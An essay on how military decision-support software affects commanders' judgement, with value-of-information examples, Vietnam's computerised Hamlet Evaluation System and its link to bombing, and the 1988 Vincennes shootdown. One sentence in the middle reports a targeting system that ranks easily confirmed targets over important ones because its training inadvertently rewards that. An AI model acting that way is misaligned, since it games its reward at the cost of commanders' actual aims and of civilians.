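# Automated Decision Support in War and Its Effect on Military Judgement

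## What decision-support systems do, and how more information could help or harm

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers findings, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use it to combine data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted communications, flag possible targets, rank options for attack and map the positions of friendly and enemy forces. Computers have done some of this work since the 1960s. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, has since widened the range of tasks and shortened the time they take. Commanders with these systems generally see more of the battlefield, and sooner, than their predecessors did. Whether they also make better decisions has varied a good deal from one war to the next.

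In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes decision-support systems as including tools that suggest whom or what to attack, advise on whom to detain and for how long, or try to predict what an enemy will do. Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote, so the same input always yields the same output and a user can trace the reason for it. A machine-learning system works by resemblance and probability. It might label an object a missile because the object closely matches things labelled "missile" in its training data. Computer vision, the branch of machine learning that finds and labels objects in images or video, works this way. Language models, which learn from text, can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about them and draft courses of action, meaning proposed plans for which forces do what, where and when.

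Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain any artificial intelligence, and some experts count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, argue that the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends heavily on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore its output. Some equipment can operate in either way. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in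 which an operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

### Software in the targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks through a targeting cycle, in which they set aims, find and check targets, choose weapons, strike, and assess the result. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of these doctrines into four phases, and note that in practice the phases overlap and forces may return to earlier ones.

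In the opening phase, commanders set the overall goals. Software has had little direct part in this, though computer-assisted wargames may influence the goals indirectly. In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun considered the use of software for higher-order aims more an aspiration than a reality. Software does much more in the next phase, target development. It can compare a person's movements and contacts with those of known suspects and nominate the person as a target, rank nominations by priority, estimate the likely harm to nearby civilians, and match a weapon to a building. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for matching weapons to buildings, which it says it trained on military doctrine and the law of war. During the strike, software can track a moving target and show which aircraft or guns are available. Afterwards it can compare images to estimate the damage. The Maven Smart System,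 the American military's best-known platform of this kind, combines several of these functions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how the steps might fit together. Analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.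 People make every choice in this account, but each time they choose from a list that software has drawn up, and a building or an explanation missing from that list is unlikely to be discussed.

### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

Developers most often promise better situational awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, and the National Academies applied it to infantry soldiers. It has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things in one's surroundings, comprehension is understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projection is anticipating what they will do in the near future.

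Suppose a camera shows a lorry stopping behind the same house three nights in a row. Seeing the lorry is perception, which a better camera or a longer flight improves. Working out whether it brings rockets or flour is comprehension, which may require knowing who lives in the house, what the neighbours buy and when the local bakery takes deliveries. Predicting whether it will return tomorrow is projection. Sensors mostly help with perception. They help with comprehension and projection only as far as a person or program can interpret what they record, so a commander can see the lorry clearly and still be wrong about why it is there.

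Newer software attempts all three of Endsley's levels. The ICRC contrasts an older output that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with a newer one that gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The newer output combines perception, comprehension and a recommendation under a single confidence figure. It also begins to involve judgement, which Endsley's scheme does not cover. Judgement means deciding what matters, how much error is acceptable and what to do, given what one believes to be true. The 85% figure does not help a commander who has not decided how much confidence a strike requires.

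### What the software's advocates and critics claim

Commanders who use these systems say they relieve staff of drudgery. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools sift large amounts of data so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Chatham House, 2026, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*). He said that processes which once took hours or days now took seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised that a network of AI agents would inform officers sooner and more fully, with human judgement still "at the center of every targeting decision" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). This reasoning has some force, because a staff that no longer spends its night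 watching video has more time for hard cases, and software can compare more sources than any team of analysts. But Cooper's figures measure only speed, so they do not establish that the decisions were smarter.

Human Rights Watch takes nearly the opposite view in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), arguing that decision support can degrade "rather than augment" human judgement. A system's inference may rest on incomplete or unrepresentative data, and the screen may not show this, so the officer applies the law to information that he or she cannot test. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), also reject the assumption that such tools merely assist. They argue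 that once software identifies, selects and nominates targets, it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions of legal weight. The mechanism in these arguments is plausible, but only cases and experiments can show how often it operates and how strongly.

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the international security scholar Jon Lindsay divide a decision into parts, which Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, lists as data, prediction, judgement and action. They argue that as machine learning lowers the price of prediction, the good data and clear judgement it requires become more valuable, much as cheaper cars make roads more valuable. They doubt that either is as plentiful in war as in commerce. A retailer can learn from millions of similar purchases and has a settled idea of what it wants, while an army may have only a handful of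 battles to learn from and a contested aim. They conclude that relying on AI makes people more important in war, and they expect friction and chronic controversy rather than the rapid robotic campaigns that others expect.

Their position is compatible with parts of the other two. Making predictions easier to produce could free a commander to judge, as Cooper hopes, but it could also overwhelm one who has never worked out what the predictions are for.

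### Why free information should never hurt

The mathematician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that if one source of evidence contains everything that another does, an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse with the richer source, whatever the stakes. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of a closely related result, that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff.

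Let u(a, s) be the payoff from taking action a when the true state of the world is s. Without further information, the best anyone can do is choose the action with the highest expected payoff:

V₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Now let the decision-maker see a signal x before choosing. For each possible signal there is a best action, and the expected payoff beforehand is the average over signals:

V₁ = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ]

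V₁ cannot be smaller than V₀. A decision-maker who ignores the signal and always takes the old action still averages V₀. Choosing the best action for each signal does at least as well, and it does better if some signal makes another action better than the old one.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the result. A commander must decide whether to strike a building that is equally likely to be military or civilian. Striking a military building scores +1, striking a civilian one scores −4, and holding fire scores 0. If p is the probability that the building is military, the expected score for striking is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is above zero only when p exceeds 80%. With no further information, p is 50%, so the commander holds fire.

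A decision-support system now labels the building "military". The system is right 75% of the time for both kinds of building, so the probability that the building is military is 75%. A commander who knows this holds fire and scores 0, as before. A commander who believes the system is right 95% of the time expects to gain 0.75 by striking, so strikes, but averages −0.25. If the system were right 90% of the time, striking would average +0.5.

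| True reliability | What the commander believes | Response to the label "military" | Average payoff per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | Holds fire | 0 |
| 75% | 95% | Strikes | −0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | Strikes | +0.5 |
| 90% | 75% | Holds fire | 0, where +0.5 was available |

The same system, with the same error rate, can do harm under one commander but not another. The example also shows the difference between prediction and judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The system supplies the probability, but people must decide how bad a wrong strike is, here −4, because no sensor can measure that. If they had counted a wrong strike as −1, the threshold would be 50% and even the weaker system would justify an attack. At −9, the threshold would be 90%.

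### How more information can do harm

Blackwell and Good assumed an ideal decision-maker, information without cost and a world that does not fight back. War can break each assumption.

A commander can misread a system's reliability, the failure in the table's second row, even with an accurate test report. Suppose that 20 of 100 buildings are military. A system that is right 90% of the time will correctly label 18 of them as military, but it will also label 8 civilian buildings as military. A "military" label is therefore correct 69% of the time, and a strike on a building with that label loses about 0.54 on average. A developer who tested the system on equal numbers of military and civilian buildings would honestly have reported 90%.

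The ICRC cites estimates that decision-support systems could cut the time needed to search for and analyse a target from hours to minutes, and reduce tasks that take minutes to seconds. A staff can use the time saved to deliberate or to carry out more attacks. If it chooses more attacks, each decision gets less thought than before, so getting information faster in effect leaves less time to weigh it. The ICRC points out that the US Army has treated "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

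Software can also displace the checks that people used to make. In the example, a single source that is right 75% of the time does not justify a strike. But if two such sources independently assess 16 military and 16 civilian buildings, both will, on average, mark 9 of the military buildings as military and only 1 of the civilian ones. A building that both mark as military therefore has a 90% chance of being military, which is enough to justify a strike. An analyst who trusts the software and doesn't check a second source loses this gain in accuracy. So does one who checks a second screen that draws on the same data, because the two sources are not independent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect checking to weaken most where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the pace is fast.

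Unlike the weather, an enemy adapts to attempts to predict it. An opponent who learns what a system looks for can hide it, imitate it or place it beside a school. The ICRC warns that deliberate deception can quickly make training data obsolete. Opponents may also feed false signals to the sensors or corrupt the training data itself. If such measures cut a system's reliability from 90% to 75% and nobody notices, the commander keeps striking and the average payoff falls from +0.5 to −0.25. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of contest to become routine, with data and judgement as attractive targets.

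Finally, an organisation's aims can drift towards what the system measures, so the payoffs may not stay fixed as they do in the proof. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that ranks easily confirmed targets above more important ones because its training inadvertently rewards it for them. A headquarters' aims can drift in the same way even when the software has no fault. If it counts strikes carried out but rarely investigates who died, its records will leave out the −4, and a campaign that loses by its own stated values will look like a success.

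Two habits make people more likely to misjudge a system's reliability. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. The ICRC notes that the risk grows when the output fits what the user already expected. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own view, as the commander in the table's last row does. Psychologists have measured both in experiments. Calibrated trust lies between the two and means confidence that matches how often the system is right in the current conditions. Telling officers to be sceptical will not produce it, because scepticism towards a good system also does harm, sometimes including civilian deaths.

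### The duty of precaution and the gap in American policy

International law assigns the decision to attack to people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions: verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and assess the harm they expect. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the core of this duty as customary law that binds every state. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations.

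Planners must assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC accepts that a well-designed decision-support system may help them do so. But it considers that relying solely on one system's output to judge a target lawful is unlikely to satisfy this duty. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack, and so leaves itself less time to verify targets, cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

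American policy covers weapons more fully than the advice that precedes their use. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", demands realistic testing, and requires senior approval for many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that compiles a target list, from which an officer selects and a pilot strikes, is therefore exempt from the directive's reviews, however much it influenced the selection. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say this approach rests on a flawed presumption that a system preserves human judgement as long as it does not itself fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*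 notes that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps in a row also have no clear place in the directive's categories.

The directive may change. In June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version.

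Decision aids are covered by six tenets of "responsible AI" that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, but its officials do not treat them as binding rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of them tools for tactical decisions. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

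## Vietnam: computer ratings of villages and the bombing they guided

The United States tried an early form of computer decision support in South Vietnam, where it was helping the government fight a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong. The war had few front lines, so officers could not measure progress by ground taken, and many counted enemy dead instead. In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary and a former president of Ford, asked the CIA for a computerised way to track conditions in the countryside. The Hamlet Evaluation System began work in January 1967 and ran until 1973. (A hamlet is a small settlement, and several make up a village.)

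Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* describes the original version of the rating system. Each month an American military adviser in every district graded each hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators, such as guerrilla attacks, schooling and farm programmes. Clerks in Saigon put the grades on punch cards, one for each of 11,355 hamlets, and a computer turned them into tables and maps. Until then advisers had typed narrative reports, some hundreds of pages long, which few commanders read.

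Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the military hired a consulting firm to make the grading more objective. From July 1969 a mainframe computer, rather than the advisers, worked out the grades from answers to 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy. Advisers and their subordinates answered the questions by visiting hamlets and interviewing residents, working with South Vietnamese officials. The work could fall to people who barely knew the place. Warnock (2019), in *Bill Warnock's War Story # 6*, recalls having to complete one district's quarterly report on a short stay there during a communist offensive in 1972.

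### How the computer graded a hamlet

The economists Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the algorithm from old computer tapes and uncatalogued military papers. Most of the questions fell into 19 groups. For each group the computer started by treating the five classes, A to E, as equally likely. It then applied Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to one answer after another. This required an estimate of how likely each answer would be in a hamlet of each class. Finally the computer gave an A 5 points, a B 4 and so on down to 1 for an E, and averaged the points using the revised probabilities as weights. If pₖ is the probability of getting the observed answers in a hamlet worth k points, then:

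score = Σ k·pₖ / Σ pₖ

Suppose a group contains only one question, whether guerrillas collected taxes from residents. In this invented example, officers estimate the chance of a "yes" at 20% in an A hamlet, 30% in a B, 40% in a C, 50% in a D and 59% in an E. A hamlet where the answer is "yes" then scores 4.99/1.99, or 2.51. If the officers had put the estimate for an E at 61%, the same hamlet would have scored 5.01/2.01, or 2.49. The computer rounded each group's score to the nearest whole number, so the hamlet would get a 3 (a C) with the 59% estimate and a 2 (a D) with the 61% estimate.

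The real estimates were rough enough for such differences to matter. For one of the groups, the designers surveyed field officers to get the probabilities, and the replies varied widely. The designers discarded the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. The officers' probabilities often did not sum to one, according to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016), an earlier version of the study.

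The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 3.51 and 3.51 would have them rounded to 4 and 4, and get a B. A hamlet with scores of 4.49 and 3.49 would have them rounded to 4 and 3, and get a C, although its unrounded average was almost half a point higher than the first hamlet's. Nobody could see this in the output, because the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. For an individual hamlet, planners saw only the overall grade.

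Planners considered that grade along with the region's military goals, enemy movements and the position of friendly forces when they allocated each week's preplanned bombing. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and commanders planned most of them in advance, under a quota. Before 1968 a planner had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft. As the air war grew, the military cut that procedure back to keep up with the number of flights.

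### Two nearly identical hamlets

Planners tended to bomb hamlets where the insurgency was already strong, so simply comparing bombed hamlets with unbombed ones would reveal little about the effect of bombing. Dell and Querubin used the rounding of scores to avoid this problem. Two hamlets might match on everything except one group of questions, where one scores 2.49 and the other 2.51. Life in the two places is practically the same, but if that group's rounded score decides the overall grade, one hamlet gets a D and the other a C. If planners bomb the D hamlet more often, comparing the two comes close to a controlled experiment. Across thousands of hamlets near such boundaries, chance differences should largely cancel out, so any later gap between hamlets just below a boundary and those just above it is probably an effect of the bombing.

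Their sample covers about 12,200 hamlets in some 2,265 villages between 1970 and 1972, and includes each hamlet once, at the first time it came near a boundary between grades. In the next quarter, hamlets just below a boundary had air or artillery strikes near homes in 5.4 percentage points more months than those just above it, against an average of 28%. From then until the American withdrawal the gap averaged 4.4 points, against an average of 26%. The gap was not the same at every boundary:

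| Boundary | Monthly chance of a strike just above | Just below | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | about 5% | about 10% | 35% |
| B–C | about 25% | about 30% | 46% |
| C–D | about 50% | about 50% | 16% |
| D–E | about 55% | nearly 75% | 3% |

The grade made no visible difference at the C–D boundary, where the hamlets in the example fall. The findings come mostly from fairly secure hamlets near the top two boundaries.

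The method assumes that nothing else about the hamlets changes abruptly at a boundary, that the grade affects bombing, and that it affects the hamlets only through bombing. Before grading, hamlets on either side had similar levels of guerrilla activity, schooling, trade and earlier bombing. Advisers could hardly move a hamlet across a boundary, because the probabilities were secret and the calculation needed a mainframe. During a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated grades but the military did not circulate them, bombing did not jump at the boundaries. Ground operations, naval attacks, local militias and development teams also did not shift in the quarter after grading. That last check matters most because, if the grades had also moved troops, the troops' effects would have been mixed with those of the bombing.

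### What the bombing did

Moving from no bombing to the average amount had these estimated effects over the rest of the American war:

| Outcome | Sample average | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
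| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The guerrilla squads were part-time fighters from the village itself, so the increase suggests that residents joined, not just that fighters arrived from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin found little effect on neighbouring places, and most of it was in the same direction. They think anger at civilian deaths is the most likely explanation. Half the bombs from the F-105, a common aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the target, which was accurate enough to hit a village but not to pick out the guerrillas in it. Economic damage seems to have been weaker and slower to appear, though the data are too noisy to rule it out as a cause.

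Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. A planner who saw the grade fall might well have concluded that the hamlet needed more bombs.

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The 95% range for the guerrilla-squad figure is about 5 to 49 points, and the estimates for attacks and civic organisations are less than two standard errors from zero. Being just below a boundary raised bombing by only 4.4 points, so estimating the effect of going from no bombing to the average of 26% means scaling up the observed difference about sixfold, which assumes that harm grows in proportion to bombing.

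The results could also reflect biased reporting, because most of the outcomes come from the advisers' own questionnaires. An adviser might have reported fewer guerrillas after a strike to show that bombing worked, or more to justify another strike. Dell and Querubin therefore looked at separate records. American battalion operations became more common near heavily bombed hamlets, as one would expect if troops were responding to trouble. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a boundary reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective, although these surveys covered far fewer hamlets. The pattern is the same in all three sources, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

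### The Marines' region and the Army's

Dell and Querubin made a second comparison that does not depend on the grades, using 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the border between two military regions of South Vietnam. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost region, and the Army commanded the one next to it. The Marines put small units in villages, worked with local militias and built schools and clinics. The Army relied on large raids and heavy firepower.

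On the Marines' side of the border, an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points less likely and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely. The averages for the area were about a third. Education and health services were better on the Marines' side, but the Viet Cong's political organisation was about as active on both sides. In opinion surveys, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, but so few hamlets near the border had taken part that this comparison had to include hamlets up to 100 kilometres away.

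These results fit the bombing results but are weaker evidence. The number of Viet Cong attacks was similar on the two sides before the Marines arrived, and soldiers in the two services had similar test scores. But the services differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts, and the comparison cannot show which part of the Marines' approach mattered.

### How good were the ratings?

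The best contemporary test examined the original version, in which advisers chose the grades. The Army hired a research company, Simulmatics, to check the grades in the field in 1967. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports interviews with advisers in 40 districts and with 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts converted the villagers' answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades. On security, the advisers' grades correlated at 0.53 with both the hamlet chiefs' grades and the analysts' own, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On development, the correlation was 0.30 with the chiefs' grades and 0.14 with the analysts'.

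Ordinary residents' overall ratings hardly matched the advisers', with a correlation of only 0.07. The two ratings were within one letter grade of each other in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%. The advisers' agreement with the chiefs is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because 45% of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources. The interviewers could not safely visit hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so the ratings were not tested where the war was going worst.

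Pool and colleagues nevertheless judged the system "a very useful tool" for following overall progress, and recommended keeping it. They considered its security trends reasonably reliable for districts and the whole country, and found no sign that advisers inflated their grades as their tours went on. They were more cautious about individual hamlets, where they did not trust the separate indicators. The Bayesian version replaced the advisers' grading but still depended on what advisers and local officials could find out.

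Feichtinger (2022) notes in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that the system was highly controversial at the time. In December 1968, after it had failed to warn of that year's Tet Offensive, Congressman John Tunney summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". He argued that advisers left after a year and that villagers had good reason to fear being seen talking to a foreign soldier.

Belcher describes how the security figures could count a family that fled the bombing as progress, a problem that better interviewing would not have fixed. In 1967 the number of people counted as secure rose by 500,000, about the number who had fled to refugee camps. Robert Komer, who ran the American programme to win over the countryside, did not deny that the count might include refugees, and said that people moving into secured areas did improve the figures. George Allen, a CIA officer who had helped design the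 system, later estimated that 2,000 hamlets disappeared during the war, which he attributed largely to American operations, above all bombing.

Still, the system has to be judged against the alternatives, which were body counts that mixed civilians with fighters and long reports that few people read. South Vietnam had no reliable census, so the system became the only comprehensive record of where people lived. Dell and Querubin find that large changes in the score closely tracked changes in security. They also note that scores tended to fall over the period they studied, which is hard to reconcile with one former adviser's claim that his colleagues steadily inflated them. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher also used the data, in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, to show that killings of civilians depended on how firmly each side controlled the territory.

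### Data, rounding or theory

Dell and Querubin measured what extra bombing did to hamlets where the grade made the difference in the decision to bomb. Their result is not evidence that the ratings were inaccurate, because their method would work equally well whether D hamlets really were less secure than C hamlets on average or the grades near a boundary were little better than chance.

Rounding explains which of two similar hamlets was bombed, but not why the bombing backfired. If planners had seen the unrounded scores of 2.49 and 2.51, they might have treated the hamlets alike, perhaps bombing both or neither. Bombing a similar hamlet instead would have moved the harm there.

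More of the fault lay in the data, mainly in what they left out. A grade summarised how insecure a hamlet was, but not where the guerrillas slept or whether a bomb could reach them without killing their neighbours. Air Force records give no type of target for 71% of the strikes in the sample, and list a "confirmed enemy" for only 9%. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade, so the study's results apply to bombing based on thin intelligence and cannot show whether the better-informed strikes worked.

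The larger fault was probably the theory that firepower would make a hamlet secure. McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow, the national security advisers who argued for force, expected punishment to deter villagers from helping the insurgents. American leaflets warned people that their village would be destroyed if they supported the Viet Cong, but unarmed farmers had no way to expel armed guerrillas. If bombing such hamlets strengthened the insurgency, more accurate grades would only have strengthened it further by helping planners find more hamlets to bomb.

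The military had the data to test this theory. Its questionnaires recorded whether bombs or shells had landed near homes in the past month and whether guerrillas were active. Dell and Querubin drew much of their evidence that the bombing was backfiring from the same answers the computer had used to grade the hamlets. The historian Gregory Daddis argues that the main failing was relying on summary statistics without working out what they implied about the policy's effectiveness, and Ben Connable has since made a broader case against centralised war metrics.

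## Two air-defence systems: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The planners who read hamlet grades in Vietnam allocated bombing a week at a time, but a crew defending against air attack may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. Two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, track aircraft and missiles by radar, help operators tell friends from enemies, and guide missiles to the target. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes crew misreported correct Aegis data about the airliner, whereas the Patriot crews accepted incorrect classifications from their system.

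### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

That morning the Vincennes entered Iranian waters while fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired on its helicopter. One of its guns jammed, and it turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from desks in the combat information centre, where Captain Will Rogers and his crew were. They also had reasons to expect an air attack. Intelligence had warned of an unusual assault over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark.

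An American inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's computer tapes with the crew's testimony. Its report, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), gives the following sequence, shown here with times in local time and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
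|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14; another tags the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
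| 10:22 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers lets the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, a coordinator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key at five seconds past the minute |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner never descended and never sent the military code. Aircraft identify themselves with transponders, which answer a coded radio query. Flight 655 sent code 6760 throughout in Mode III, a setting that both civilian and military aircraft use. However, one operator's separate readout showed a reply in Mode II, a military setting, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Because he had to move the readout's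 range setting by hand, it kept picking up signals from the area around the runway while the airliner flew towards the ship. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II signal to Flight 655.

Nobody has fully explained the false reports of a descent. Navy medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was sure he was tracking an attacking F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The inquiry also thought he might have read out the shrinking range and been misheard as giving the altitude, or confused the two numbers on his console. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) describes another theory. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that another American ship,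 the USS Sides, had given it. Soon afterwards, 4474 was reassigned to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have learned of a descending plane.

The inquiry's log gives this theory some support. About two minutes before Rogers fired, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and saw an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported Flight 655's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. But the log has no record of the operator telling anyone what he saw, and the inquiry concluded that no mix-up of tracks on the data link had occurred.

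Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his senior air-warfare officer for the rest. That officer's console showed the altitude, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers had also rearranged the team for the Persian Gulf, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that normally provided a second check.

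By the end Rogers believed that an F-14 was diving towards him, gaining speed and ignoring his warnings. Much of his other evidence was weak, because either an airliner or an attacker could have produced it. The aircraft gave off no radar signals, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off. It was three or four miles from the centre of its air route, but the route was 20 miles wide. It answered none of the ship's nine warnings, but five of these went out on a military channel, and the Navy had told arriving ships that neither Iranians nor airliners would reply there. The pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the civilian emergency channel.

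Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft heading straight for his ship during a battle. The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless, though his decision was easier because it was not heading for his ship.

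The crew's version also misled the public for a time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the plane had been outside its normal air corridor and diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

### What Aegis displayed

Later accounts contradict one another about whether Aegis recognised the airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that it identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but cites a 2018 magazine article for this, not the inquiry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how far West Point cadets trust machine advice, cites the 2024 paper and presents the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis "correctly identified" an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Stanley Center, an American policy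 foundation, says instead that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

The Department of Defense report supports neither account. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, course, speed, altitude and Mode III code, but did not classify it as an airliner or a fighter. The radar operators could not tell how big it was. The code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. One crew member labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran, and another added "F-14". Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this still required human judgement.

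The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject. Their mistake was to believe one another's spoken reports when the numbers on their consoles contradicted those reports. Fogarty's report concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because with the same data he would still have faced an unidentified aircraft closing at more than six miles a minute.

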